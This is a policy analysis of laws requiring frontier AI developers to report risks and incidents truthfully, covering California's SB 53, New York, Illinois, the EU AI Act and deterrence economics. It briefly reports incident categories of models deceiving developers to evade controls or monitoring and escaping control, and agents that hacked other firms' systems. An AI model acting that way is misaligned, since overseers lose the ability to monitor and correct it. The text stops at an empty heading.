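# Making Frontier AI Developers' Disclosures to Regulators Truthful and Complete

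## What frontier developers must tell regulators

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since 2024, the European Union and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these companies to disclose what dangers their models pose and what has gone wrong with them. Much of this information comes from dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The rest concerns safety incidents, which are events in which a model causes or threatens harm, or acts outside its developer's control.

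These laws create self-disclosure regimes, in which the regulator learns about a company mainly from the company's own reports. *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that because companies hold much of the technical expertise, California lets them design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, which later policy can draw on. That evidence is useful only if it is true and omits nothing important. A state emergency agency cannot repeat a company's tests because it has no copy of the model, and it will seldom hear of an incident inside the company's systems unless the company or an employee reports it.

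### Four ways a report can fail

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and then reports to a state agency. The report may be false, as when the model gave substantial help and the company writes that it gave none. It may be true but misleading, as when the company writes that the model refused every dangerous request, in wording that most readers would take to mean the model lacks the knowledge. It may omit something, such as the one test out of four that came out badly. Or the developer may not know the truth. If its staff make only a weak effort to draw out the ability and the model fails, the company may sincerely report that the danger is absent. Researchers use the term elicitation for drawing out a model's abilities through methods such as careful prompting, tools, extra training and repeated attempts.

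Legal rules differ in which of these failures they cover. A ban on false statements covers lies. A ban on misleading statements also covers half-truths and some omissions, because leaving out a bad test result can make a statement about good ones misleading. Only a duty of completeness covers omissions that don't distort any particular statement. Ignorance is harder to deal with. A strict rule against false statements would punish a developer that unknowingly said something false because it tested badly, while a rule against dishonesty would not, and neither rule specifies how thoroughly developers must investigate. Most such rules also require the false or missing fact to be material, meaning important enough to count as a violation.

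### California's SB 53, clause by clause

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois modelled their own laws on it, so its wording matters beyond California. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an archive copy of the full text.

The Act applies to any company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Act addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over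 $1 billion of property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must first publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and handles risks from internal use of its models. The Act sets no thresholds itself, but it requires the company to follow the rules it writes in its framework. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

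Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must list basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under the framework. It may put all this in a system card, the longer document that developers usually publish with a new model.

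Companies use some models internally for months before any customer sees them, and the Act provides a confidential channel for reporting on this use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Because of the word "any", a developer that made no assessment in the period has nothing to summarise.

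Incident reports go to the same office, and here the duty binds every frontier developer, large or not. The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury;
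- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the Office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

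One subdivision of the Act prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making one about whether they follow their frameworks. The Act does not define "materially." The ban applies outside official filings too, including to blog posts and interviews, but it covers only statements about those subjects. A loss of control that injures one person is a critical safety incident, but it falls far below the 50-casualty threshold for catastrophic risk, so a company could argue that a false account of it is not a statement about catastrophic risk.

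The ban has an exception for statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Because both conditions must hold, the exception doesn't cover sincere but careless claims, or plausible claims that the developer did not believe. This standard is close to negligence. If a developer tests its model badly and honestly reports that it is harmless, the developer breaks the law only if testing that badly was unreasonable. The Act contains no testing standards for judging this. It also doesn't make clear whether the Attorney General must disprove good faith or the company must prove it.

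No clause expressly requires a report to be complete. The penalty clause covers a large developer that fails to publish or send a "compliant document", so a transparency report that said nothing about risk assessments would break the Act. But the Act requires only a summary of those assessments, which can leave things out. If a developer ran twelve tests and described only the eleven reassuring ones, the Attorney General would have to argue that the summary was misleading, or that the missing test was an assessment under the framework and so had to be included. A developer need not report a worrying result from an informal experiment outside the framework.

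Incident reports have a related gap. A first account, written within 15 days, will often be wrong in places because the company is still investigating. A developer that learns more later "may file an amended report", but the section does not require it to. The good-faith exception covers the first account if it was honest and reasonable when the developer gave it. A developer that later discovers the truth can therefore leave the report uncorrected and arguably break no rule, provided that it does not repeat the old account.

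The Act also allows developers to redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. But the Act gives no agency the right to demand that version. To get it, the Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers or discovery in a lawsuit.

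Civil penalties depend on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. They apply to missing documents, prohibited statements, unreported incidents and departures from the framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The penalty clause covers only large developers. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must still tell the truth and report incidents, but the Act attaches no penalty for failing to do either.

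### How the final bill became weaker

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53. He then convened a working group, whose June 2025 report supplied the principles for SB 53. Although the new bill was narrower, legislators still removed several of its stricter provisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the hearing of 11 September 2025, lists the amendments and attributes them to opponents' concerns.

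Two of the changes bear directly on honesty. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the ban on false or misleading statements gained the exception for good faith and reasonableness. The earlier draft would have made a materially false claim about a model's dangers a violation whatever the company believed. Under the final wording, the company's state of mind and the quality of its testing are both open to dispute, and the company holds most of the evidence on each.

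There is a fair case for the exception. Tests of AI models give uncertain results, and a company penalized for every honest error would have reason to disclose as little as possible. A law without a duty of completeness largely permits that. The tenfold cut in the penalty is harder to justify, and the committee records it only as one concession among many.

Other amendments reduced what the state would learn. The legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential summaries. It also limited some kinds of critical incident to those that cause harm, which removed many near misses from the duty to report. Another change broadened the law by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk. An earlier draft set it at 100 deaths, twice the number in the final law, according to an analysis by the California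 Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### New York and Illinois

New York similarly scaled back its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it heavily, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold.

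The *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes the original bill as prohibiting large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in their safety documents and incident disclosures. That wording, which California's bill never had, would have directly covered omissions, but only deliberate ones. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* summarizes the amended Act as penalizing the making of "a statement" that violates section 1421(4) of the General Business Law, as well as failures to publish documents or report incidents.

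New York may nonetheless end up with the more demanding regime, because its regulator can write rules. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that incident reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also file a statement with the department giving their identity, contacts and, if privately held, ownership. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It might, for example, issue a regulation requiring developers to correct their incident reports. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. It lets the office make regulations only to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own.

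Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many duties start only in 2028. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same as New York's.

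The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version of the bill that the state Senate passed, repeats California's rule on false statements almost word for word, with the same exception, and also makes amended incident reports optional. Its only penalty for leaving a falsehood uncorrected, $1,000 a day, applies to the annual disclosure statement, which covers names, addresses, owners and contact details. The penalty does not apply to a company that fails to correct its description of an accident.

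The three states also start their reporting deadlines at different moments. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours run from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred, according to Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces. The Illinois Senate's version starts its 72 hours when the developer learns facts sufficient for "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The Illinois deadline is the hardest to delay. A company can postpone a deadline tied to its own formal determination by being slow to reach one, but a court can judge from the company's messages and logs when a reasonable person would have believed that an incident had occurred.

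### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, places binding duties of safety testing and incident reporting on the developers of the most powerful models, while American measures are lighter (CGTN, 2026). The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a lower threshold than the American one. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, makes these duties more specific. Companies that sign it promise a first incident report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and further reports until the incident is resolved. California leaves such follow-up reports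 optional.

The European regulator can also investigate for itself. Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and information from a developer. If the documents are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself through a programming interface or access to the source code. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in answer to an Article 91 request, whether intentionally or through negligence.

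SB 53 does not use the word "incomplete." The Act's fines for incomplete information apply only to answers, so the Commission must know enough to ask the question. For an incident report that a developer sends unprompted, the Commission would have to rely on Article 55, which requires the "relevant information" about the incident. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could impose these fines from 2 August 2026.

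### The federal accord

The United States has no federal law of this kind. On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary agreement. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" on whether their systems behave as designed, and to try to stop their tools from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Duball calls the agreement self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

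In December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the five commitments is to report to a public body.

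### Who can check

The table compares the five arrangements. For Illinois, the entries on false statements and inspection follow the Senate's version of the bill.

| | Who receives reports | Incident deadline | Rule on false statements | Maximum penalty | Regulator's power to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; framework and transparency report are public | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | No materially false or misleading statements; exception for good faith and reasonableness | $1 million per violation | None in the Act |
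| New York, RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination | Penalty for statements that violate section 1421(4) | $1 million, then $3 million | Department can make rules on further reporting |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million | Can obtain the outside auditor's report, with redactions |
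| EU, AI Act | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to information requests | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can demand documents and evaluate the model |
| Federal accord | No public body in the dated commitments | None in the dated commitments | None in the dated commitments | None; voluntary | None in the dated commitments |

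Analysts disagree about how much checking California can do. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as empowering public bodies to verify what companies claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that the Act provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Act's text better supports the advocacy group's view, because it requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports it receives but gives the office no right to question staff, see test records or run a model. The Act does protect employees who report violations. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California will need to build up independent evaluation and make sure that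 the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, although the Senate's version lets the company redact the auditor's report before the state sees it.

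## When honest reporting pays: penalties, detection and the choice to test

How much checking a regulator needs depends on what a company gains by hiding a bad result and what it would lose if the truth came out. Most economic work on this question builds on Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which assumes that a person commits an offense when its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but have different things to gain and lose.

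For a company, let G be the gain from hiding a fact, F the penalty, and p the detection probability, meaning the chance that someone discovers the falsehood and the company pays for it. If the company cares only about its average profit, the threat of a penalty deters it when

pF > G.

The left side is the expected penalty, so a 10% chance of a $50 million fine counts the same as a $5 million fine that is certain.

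### What it takes to deter a $100 million lie

Suppose an honest report of a bad test result would delay a model's release and cost the developer $100 million. The table shows, for three invented companies, how likely detection must be before hiding the result is no longer profitable. It uses California's maximum fine for one violation and the European Union's ceiling of 3% of turnover.

| Penalty | Detection probability needed to deter |
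|---|---|
| $1 million | No probability is high enough |
| $90 million (3% of $3 billion) | No probability is high enough |
| $300 million (3% of $10 billion) | Above 33% |
| $900 million (3% of $30 billion) | Above 11% |

Even if detection were certain, the $1 million fine would take back only 1% of the $100 million gain. California sets its maximum per violation, so a prosecutor could try to count each repetition of a false statement separately, but it would take more than 100 violations for the fines to exceed the gain. A fine of 3% of turnover is a stronger deterrent for large companies. For any company with a turnover below about $3.3 billion, however, it comes to less than $100 million, so the lie would be profitable even if the regulator were certain to detect it.

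The 11% threshold can be hard to reach because several things must happen before a company pays. If there is a 50% chance that anyone notices the missing result, a 50% chance that the agency can then prove the case, and a 40% chance that a court imposes the full fine, p is only 10%. The percentages in the European law are also maximums. If the regulator imposed a tenth of the $900 million, hiding the result would be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught.

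In Becker's formula, the offender keeps the gain after conviction. If the offender instead loses the gain when caught, the condition for deterrence becomes p(F + G) > G. For the $900 million fine, the threshold falls only from 11% to 10%. The $1 million fine, which could never deter before, now deters if the probability of detection is above 99%. Taking back the gain can therefore make a small fine more effective, but it can't replace detection. Without a fine, a company with any chance of escaping detection still gains on average by lying.

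### Why enormous fines may fail

Detection requires inspectors, equipment and lawyers, while a fine costs society little because it only transfers money. Becker showed that if offenders respond only to the expected fine (the probability of detection, p, times the fine, F), society loses least by cutting p almost to zero and raising F to compensate. This is attractive for an agency with a small staff, but it has several weaknesses.

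A company cannot pay more than it has, so Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, cap the penalty at a maximum they interpret as the offender's wealth. If a developer has $500 million in assets and a 10% chance of getting caught, no fine can impose an expected loss above $50 million.

Officials may also hesitate to impose a ruinous penalty, and that reluctance would lower the probability of conviction, Becker's p. A judge who would readily fine a company $10 million over an ambiguous sentence in a risk summary may look hard for a reason to acquit if the fine were large enough to close the company.

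Heavy fines also make concealment more worthwhile. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) summarizes a model by Innes in which violators spend resources to avoid detection. Suppose that a regulator triples a fine from $300 million to $900 million, and a developer responds by sharing bad results only by word of mouth, which leaves the regulator no documents to find. If that cuts p from 30% to 10%, the expected penalty stays at $90 million.

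Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, study pollution rules under which firms must report on their own compliance and the regulator has enforcement power. They find that, under plausible conditions, lower fines for noncompliance produce more compliance. The likely reason is that a firm facing a heavy fine for an admitted breach will falsely report that it complied, and the regulator can order firms to correct only the breaches it knows about. This supports low fines for admitted breaches and is compatible with high fines for false reports.

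Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction deters crime more than the severity of punishment does. In Becker's model, this holds only for offenders who like taking risks. Those who dislike risk respond more to severity, and those who are neutral respond equally to both. Becker cites early estimates for seven felonies in the United States, which usually found that probability had the larger effect, but evidence on burglary and car theft is a weak guide to how company boards behave. The better reason to invest in detecting false reports is that limited assets, hesitant courts and concealment all reduce how much a bigger fine can deter.

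### Discounts for companies that report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell's contribution was to add confession to Becker's model. The regulator offers a reduced penalty, r, to a company that reports its own violation. A company that has already broken the rule compares this certain cost with the expected cost of silence, and reports itself if

r ≤ pF.

The regulator does best to set r, the fine for a company that confesses, equal to pF, the probability of detection times the full fine. With a 20% detection probability and a $900 million fine, r is $180 million. A violation then costs a company $180 million on average with or without the offer, so a company that stands to gain $200 million will still commit it, and one that stands to gain $150 million still won't. Deterrence stays the same, but the regulator no longer has to look for companies that have confessed.

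Suppose that 20 out of 100 companies break a rule, and that each inspection costs $1 million. Without confessions, a regulator that inspects a fifth of the companies spends $20 million. If the 20 violators report themselves, it needs to inspect only a fifth of the other 80, which costs $16 million. Confession also benefits companies that dislike risk, because it removes uncertainty. Arun Malik, who independently studied the regulation of random pollution, also concluded in 1993 that self-reporting can save monitoring costs.

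The agency must process every confession and collect every reduced penalty, which can cancel out the saving on inspections. If p is the probability of detection, c the cost of an inspection and d the cost of handling a payment, Kaplow and Shavell calculate that each confession saves pc − (1 − p)d. At a detection probability of 20%, this is positive only if an inspection costs more than four times as much as handling a payment. Capability evaluations should easily exceed that ratio, since repeating one takes specialists, computing power and access to the model. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, point out that even if every violator confesses, the agency must still pay to stay ready to investigate, or companies will stop believing the threat.

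The right discount for self-reporting is F(1 − p), where F is the fine and p is the chance of detection, so it must be large where detection is weak. A regulator that would catch one violator in ten has to take 90% off the fine. The discount should also shrink as evidence accumulates, from a large reduction for a developer that reports before anyone suspects it to almost none for one that reports after a journalist has contacted it. Kaplow and Shavell observed that actual reductions are often modest even where the chance of punishment is well below one, which gives violators little reason to confess. Some violators also fail to report because they underestimate their risk, don't realize they have broken a rule, or know that detection is unlikely in their case.

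#### When confessing costs more than the fine

Kaplow and Shavell's violator keeps the gain after confessing. A developer that reveals a hidden test result usually does not, because the report brings on the very delay that it was trying to avoid. If L is this further loss, the developer reports only if

r + L ≤ pF.

Suppose L is $100 million and the full fine is $900 million. At a detection probability of 20%, the expected penalty for silence is $180 million, so the reduced penalty can be at most $80 million. At 10%, the expected penalty is $90 million, which is less than L, so even a full pardon would not persuade the company to report. Leniency cannot make up for detection that is too weak to deter the lie. It works better for past breaches whose benefits the company has already collected, such as skipping a promised test on a model that it has since withdrawn.

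A discount can also be too generous. If r falls below pF, some companies that would have obeyed the rule will break it and then report themselves. Stafford explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guards against this by never waiving the part of a penalty equal to what the company saved by not complying.

Yet a regulator might accept some loss of deterrence in exchange for early warning of a danger. *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* models programs in which the information itself has value. For example, a warning about an AI model that helps people make weapons could lead other developers to test theirs. In another model by Innes, also in Stafford's summary, polluters that report themselves always clean up, while those that stay silent do so only when caught. But in that model, generous terms for self-reporting can also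 reduce the care that companies take beforehand.

#### Partial confessions

A company with a serious violation might confess to a minor one, hoping the regulator won't inspect it further. Kaplow and Shavell propose varying the inspection rate with the report. Suppose a company can pay at most $900 million in total, and the reduced penalties for reporting are $180 million for a serious violation and $90 million for a minor one. The regulator inspects 20% of the companies that report nothing, 11% of those that report the minor violation, and none of those that report the serious one. A company that reports only the minor violation to hide the serious one pays $90 million at once and faces an 11% chance of paying another $810 million. On average it pays about $180 million, so it gains essentially nothing over reporting the serious violation.

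Under this scheme, a regulator would check capability evaluations most heavily when they report that a model is harmless. If it concentrated instead on developers who admit to problems, it would reward silence. Partial confession is a real risk, because Pfaff and Sanchirico's later *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the typical violation companies disclosed under the EPA's leniency policy was relatively minor.

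Inspections can also be wrong, which matters for AI because a second test may fail to reproduce what the first one found. Let m be the chance that an inspection clears a company that lied, and w the chance that it finds an honest company guilty. The deterrent effect in Kaplow and Shavell's model then falls from pF to pF(1 − m − w), because both errors narrow the gap between the fines a company can expect if it lies and if it tells the truth. With m at 30% and w at 10%, a $900 million fine deters the $100 million lie only if the probability of inspection is above 18.5%, up from 11% without errors.

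### Why a company may prefer not to know

So far the company has known what it was hiding, but a developer can also avoid having anything to hide by not running the test. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that, paradoxically, a seller fails to test and disclose only if the law makes disclosure mandatory.

To see why, suppose that testing is free and disclosure is voluntary. Buyers suspect that a silent seller has a bad result, because anyone could have tested. A seller with a fairly good result therefore publishes it to escape suspicion. The remaining silent sellers are worse on average, so the best of them has a reason to publish too, and this continues until nearly everyone has published. If the law instead compels sellers to reveal whatever they know, buyers assume that a silent seller has not tested, so a seller can avoid testing without arousing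 suspicion.

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model a firm that tests if the cost, k, is no more than the private value of the information, which is the extra profit the firm expects from having it. Under mandatory disclosure, that value is the firm's average profit when buyers know the true risk, minus its profit when they assume an average risk. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm can publish a good result and withhold a bad one.

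In an example with invented figures, a developer has an 80% chance of finding that its model is safe. It will earn $500 million if buyers know the model is safe and $200 million if they know it is dangerous. Under mandatory disclosure, a developer that doesn't test earns $430 million, because buyers assume an average risk. Testing would bring in $440 million on average, so the information is worth only $10 million to the developer.

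Under voluntary disclosure, buyers are warier of silence, so a silent developer earns only $390 million. If it tests, it earns $500 million when the result is good and $390 million when it withholds a bad one, for an average of $478 million. The information is now worth the difference, $88 million. A developer whose test costs $50 million would run it under voluntary disclosure but skip it under mandatory disclosure. The information is worth more under voluntary disclosure because the developer can withhold bad results and because buyers are suspicious of untested products.

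Polinsky and Shavell conclude that society may be better off with voluntary disclosure, because firms then test more and buyers receive more good news. That conclusion is a poor guide to catastrophic risks, because regulators need the bad news most and firms in the model never volunteer it. The model also assumes that the victims are the customers, who buy less of a product they know to be dangerous. Most victims of an engineered virus would never have bought anything from the developer. The finding that a duty to disclose can reduce testing still applies to these risks.

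This does not mean legislators should relax the duty. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) studies companies that face lawsuits for hiding bad news from investors. The threat of lawsuits leads companies to volunteer less good news, but the paper finds that stricter law may still be an efficient way to get information to the market.

#### Tests that leave a trail

Testing can also expose a company because it creates evidence that may reach the regulator through logs, memos or employees who know the result. Pfaff and Sanchirico include this risk in a model of environmental audits, where a firm must investigate before it can fix anything.

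Suppose a regulator catches an unfixed problem 30% of the time if the firm has investigated and 15% of the time if it has not, the rates in the paper's own example. The problem does $90 million of harm and would cost $60 million to fix. If the fine is $300 million, a firm that has investigated expects to pay $90 million in fines if it does nothing, so it fixes the problem. A firm that never looks expects to pay only $45 million, which is less than the cost of the fix, but society loses the $30 million difference between the harm and that cost.

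Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic solution is to fine firms more if they did not investigate. If the fine for those firms were $600 million, the expected cost of ignorance would also be $90 million, and investigating would be worthwhile as long as it cost less than $30 million. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) dealt with a related problem, the incentive to monitor employees when a company is criminally liable for what they do. Pfaff and Sanchirico describe Arlen's remedy as similar, because it made the fine depend on how much the company had monitored. Shavell showed in 1992 that an ordinary fine based on the harm would be enough if investigating did not increase the risk of detection.

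A regulator often can't tell how hard a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose indirect signs. One is how the regulator found the violation. In their example, revealing documents turn up in 70% of the cases where regulators catch a firm that investigated, and in only 20% of the cases where they catch one that did not. The regulator can therefore charge one and a third times the harm when it finds such documents and eight times the harm when it does not. Either type of firm then expects to pay exactly the harm that it causes. (Their text gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but their equations balance only at four-thirds.)

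This reverses the usual instinct to punish a company more severely when its files show that it knew. A developer whose records revealed thorough testing would pay less than one with no records, provided that the regulator had found the violation on its own. Another of their proposals would add a fine for ignorance of any harm that the firm would have fixed had it known. California's law only partly does this, because it excuses reasonable ignorance.

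Pfaff and Sanchirico also consider reducing penalties for firms that disclose problems. This works in their model because only a firm that has looked for problems has any to disclose. But they warn that firms may report only the milder problems they find, or invent moderate ones to distract the regulator. In a model by Friesen, which Stafford summarizes, if companies must fix whatever they disclose, they audit only when they intend to fix what they find, and some then make the repair without disclosing the problem.

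### Adding a duty to test

These strands combine into one condition for a frontier developer. Let k be the cost of an evaluation and q the chance that it finds a danger. A good result is worth B, because the developer can show it to customers and regulators. Knowing about a danger is worth A to the developer, which can add safeguards before an accident or a lawsuit. After a bad result the developer also bears a cost D, which is the smaller of L, the loss from reporting honestly, and pF, the expected penalty for hiding the result. The developer runs the evaluation if

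k ≤ (1 − q)B + q(A − D).

Suppose the evaluation costs $5 million and has a 30% chance of finding a danger. A good result is worth $10 million, knowing about a danger is worth $40 million, and honestly reporting one would cost $100 million. If the maximum fine for lying is $1 million, D is at most $1 million and the right side is about $19 million, so the developer tests and hides a bad result. If the fine is instead $900 million and the chance of detection is 20%, lying would cost $180 million on average. The developer would then report a bad result, so D rises to $100 million, the right side falls to minus $11 million, and the developer doesn't test.

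In this example, a much heavier penalty for lying leads the developer to skip the test instead of running it and hiding the result. The regulator learns nothing about the danger in either case, but under the heavier penalty the developer doesn't learn of it either, so no one adds safeguards.

A separate duty to test changes the calculation. If a missing test brings a fine M with probability s, the condition becomes

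k ≤ (1 − q)B + q(A − D) + sM.

The developer in the example now tests if sM is at least $16 million. A regulator that noticed four missing tests in five could reach that threshold with a fine of $20 million, a small fraction of what it takes to deter the lie. The fine can be small because s can be high. An agency can show that a developer skipped a test using only a list of required tests and the absence of a dated record for one of them, whereas to show that the developer lied about a result, it must establish what the result was.

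The duty to test cannot replace the penalty for lying, because a developer under that duty alone would test and hide a bad result. If lying also brought a sufficient chance of a heavy fine, the developer would test and report what it found. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point in general terms, arguing that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, requiring firms to disclose what they know would not harm testing.

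The European Union's AI Act already pairs the two duties. California requires a developer to assess its internal use only if its published framework commits it to doing so.

The main difficulty is specifying what counts as a test. Polinsky and Shavell note that US safety rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose their product to a flame for 30 minutes but need not measure how toxic the smoke is. Companies can comply fully without learning anything the required tests don't cover.

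Developers that design their own evaluations have even more control over what the results reveal. *Test Design*, a model of sellers who choose what to test and disclose, finds that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could make the results more informative by raising the standard for a pass. An AI developer can also satisfy a loosely worded duty to test by making a weak attempt to draw out a dangerous ability. An agency can easily check a record that a test took place, but it needs technical staff, and probably access to the model, to judge whether the test could have found anything.

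## Losing the whole patent for deceiving the patent office

A company that deceives the US patent office can lose its entire patent, whatever it is worth, instead of paying a fixed fine. Lawyers call this offense inequitable conduct, and the people who uncover it are usually competitors the company has sued. Courts have applied versions of this rule since 1933, so there is a long record of how a drastic penalty affects what companies report.

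### From a withheld document to an unenforceable patent

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. An applicant must persuade an examiner at the US Patent and Trademark Office that the invention is new and not obvious in light of the "prior art", meaning earlier products, patents and publications. No opponent takes part, and the examiner has little time, about 18 hours per application according to an estimate cited in Nexus Decode's *Do US patent examiners consider applicant-submitted prior art?* (2014).

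The office therefore relies on applicants to be candid. Its Rule 56 (37 CFR 1.56) requires inventors, their attorneys and others substantively involved in an application to disclose everything they know to be material to whether the invention deserves a patent. The rule does not require them to search for prior art they don't know about.

Under Rule 56, information is material if it adds to what the examiner already has and either is enough, before the applicant argues back, to show that a claim does not deserve a patent, or contradicts a position the applicant has taken in arguing for the patent. Claims are the numbered sentences that define what a patent covers.

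An applicant can breach this duty by leaving out a damaging publication or by submitting a false statement, such as a sworn declaration about an experiment that never took place. The examiner can rarely detect either. Others usually learn of the breach only if the patent owner later sues a competitor for copying the invention. Each side must then hand over relevant documents and let the other side question its staff under oath, a process called discovery. This lets the competitor's lawyers compare the owner's old emails and laboratory records with what the owner told the examiner.

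If a competitor accused of infringement proves that someone withheld or misstated material information in order to deceive the patent office, the court can declare the patent unenforceable. The owner loses every claim, including claims that the deception did not affect, and cannot restore them by asking the office to re-examine the patent. The Federal Circuit's leading decision, *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2011), describes further consequences. Courts have also made related patents unenforceable, and may order the owner to pay the competitor's legal fees. The competitor may also be able to sue under antitrust law for three times its losses.

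### Three frauds and a broader rule

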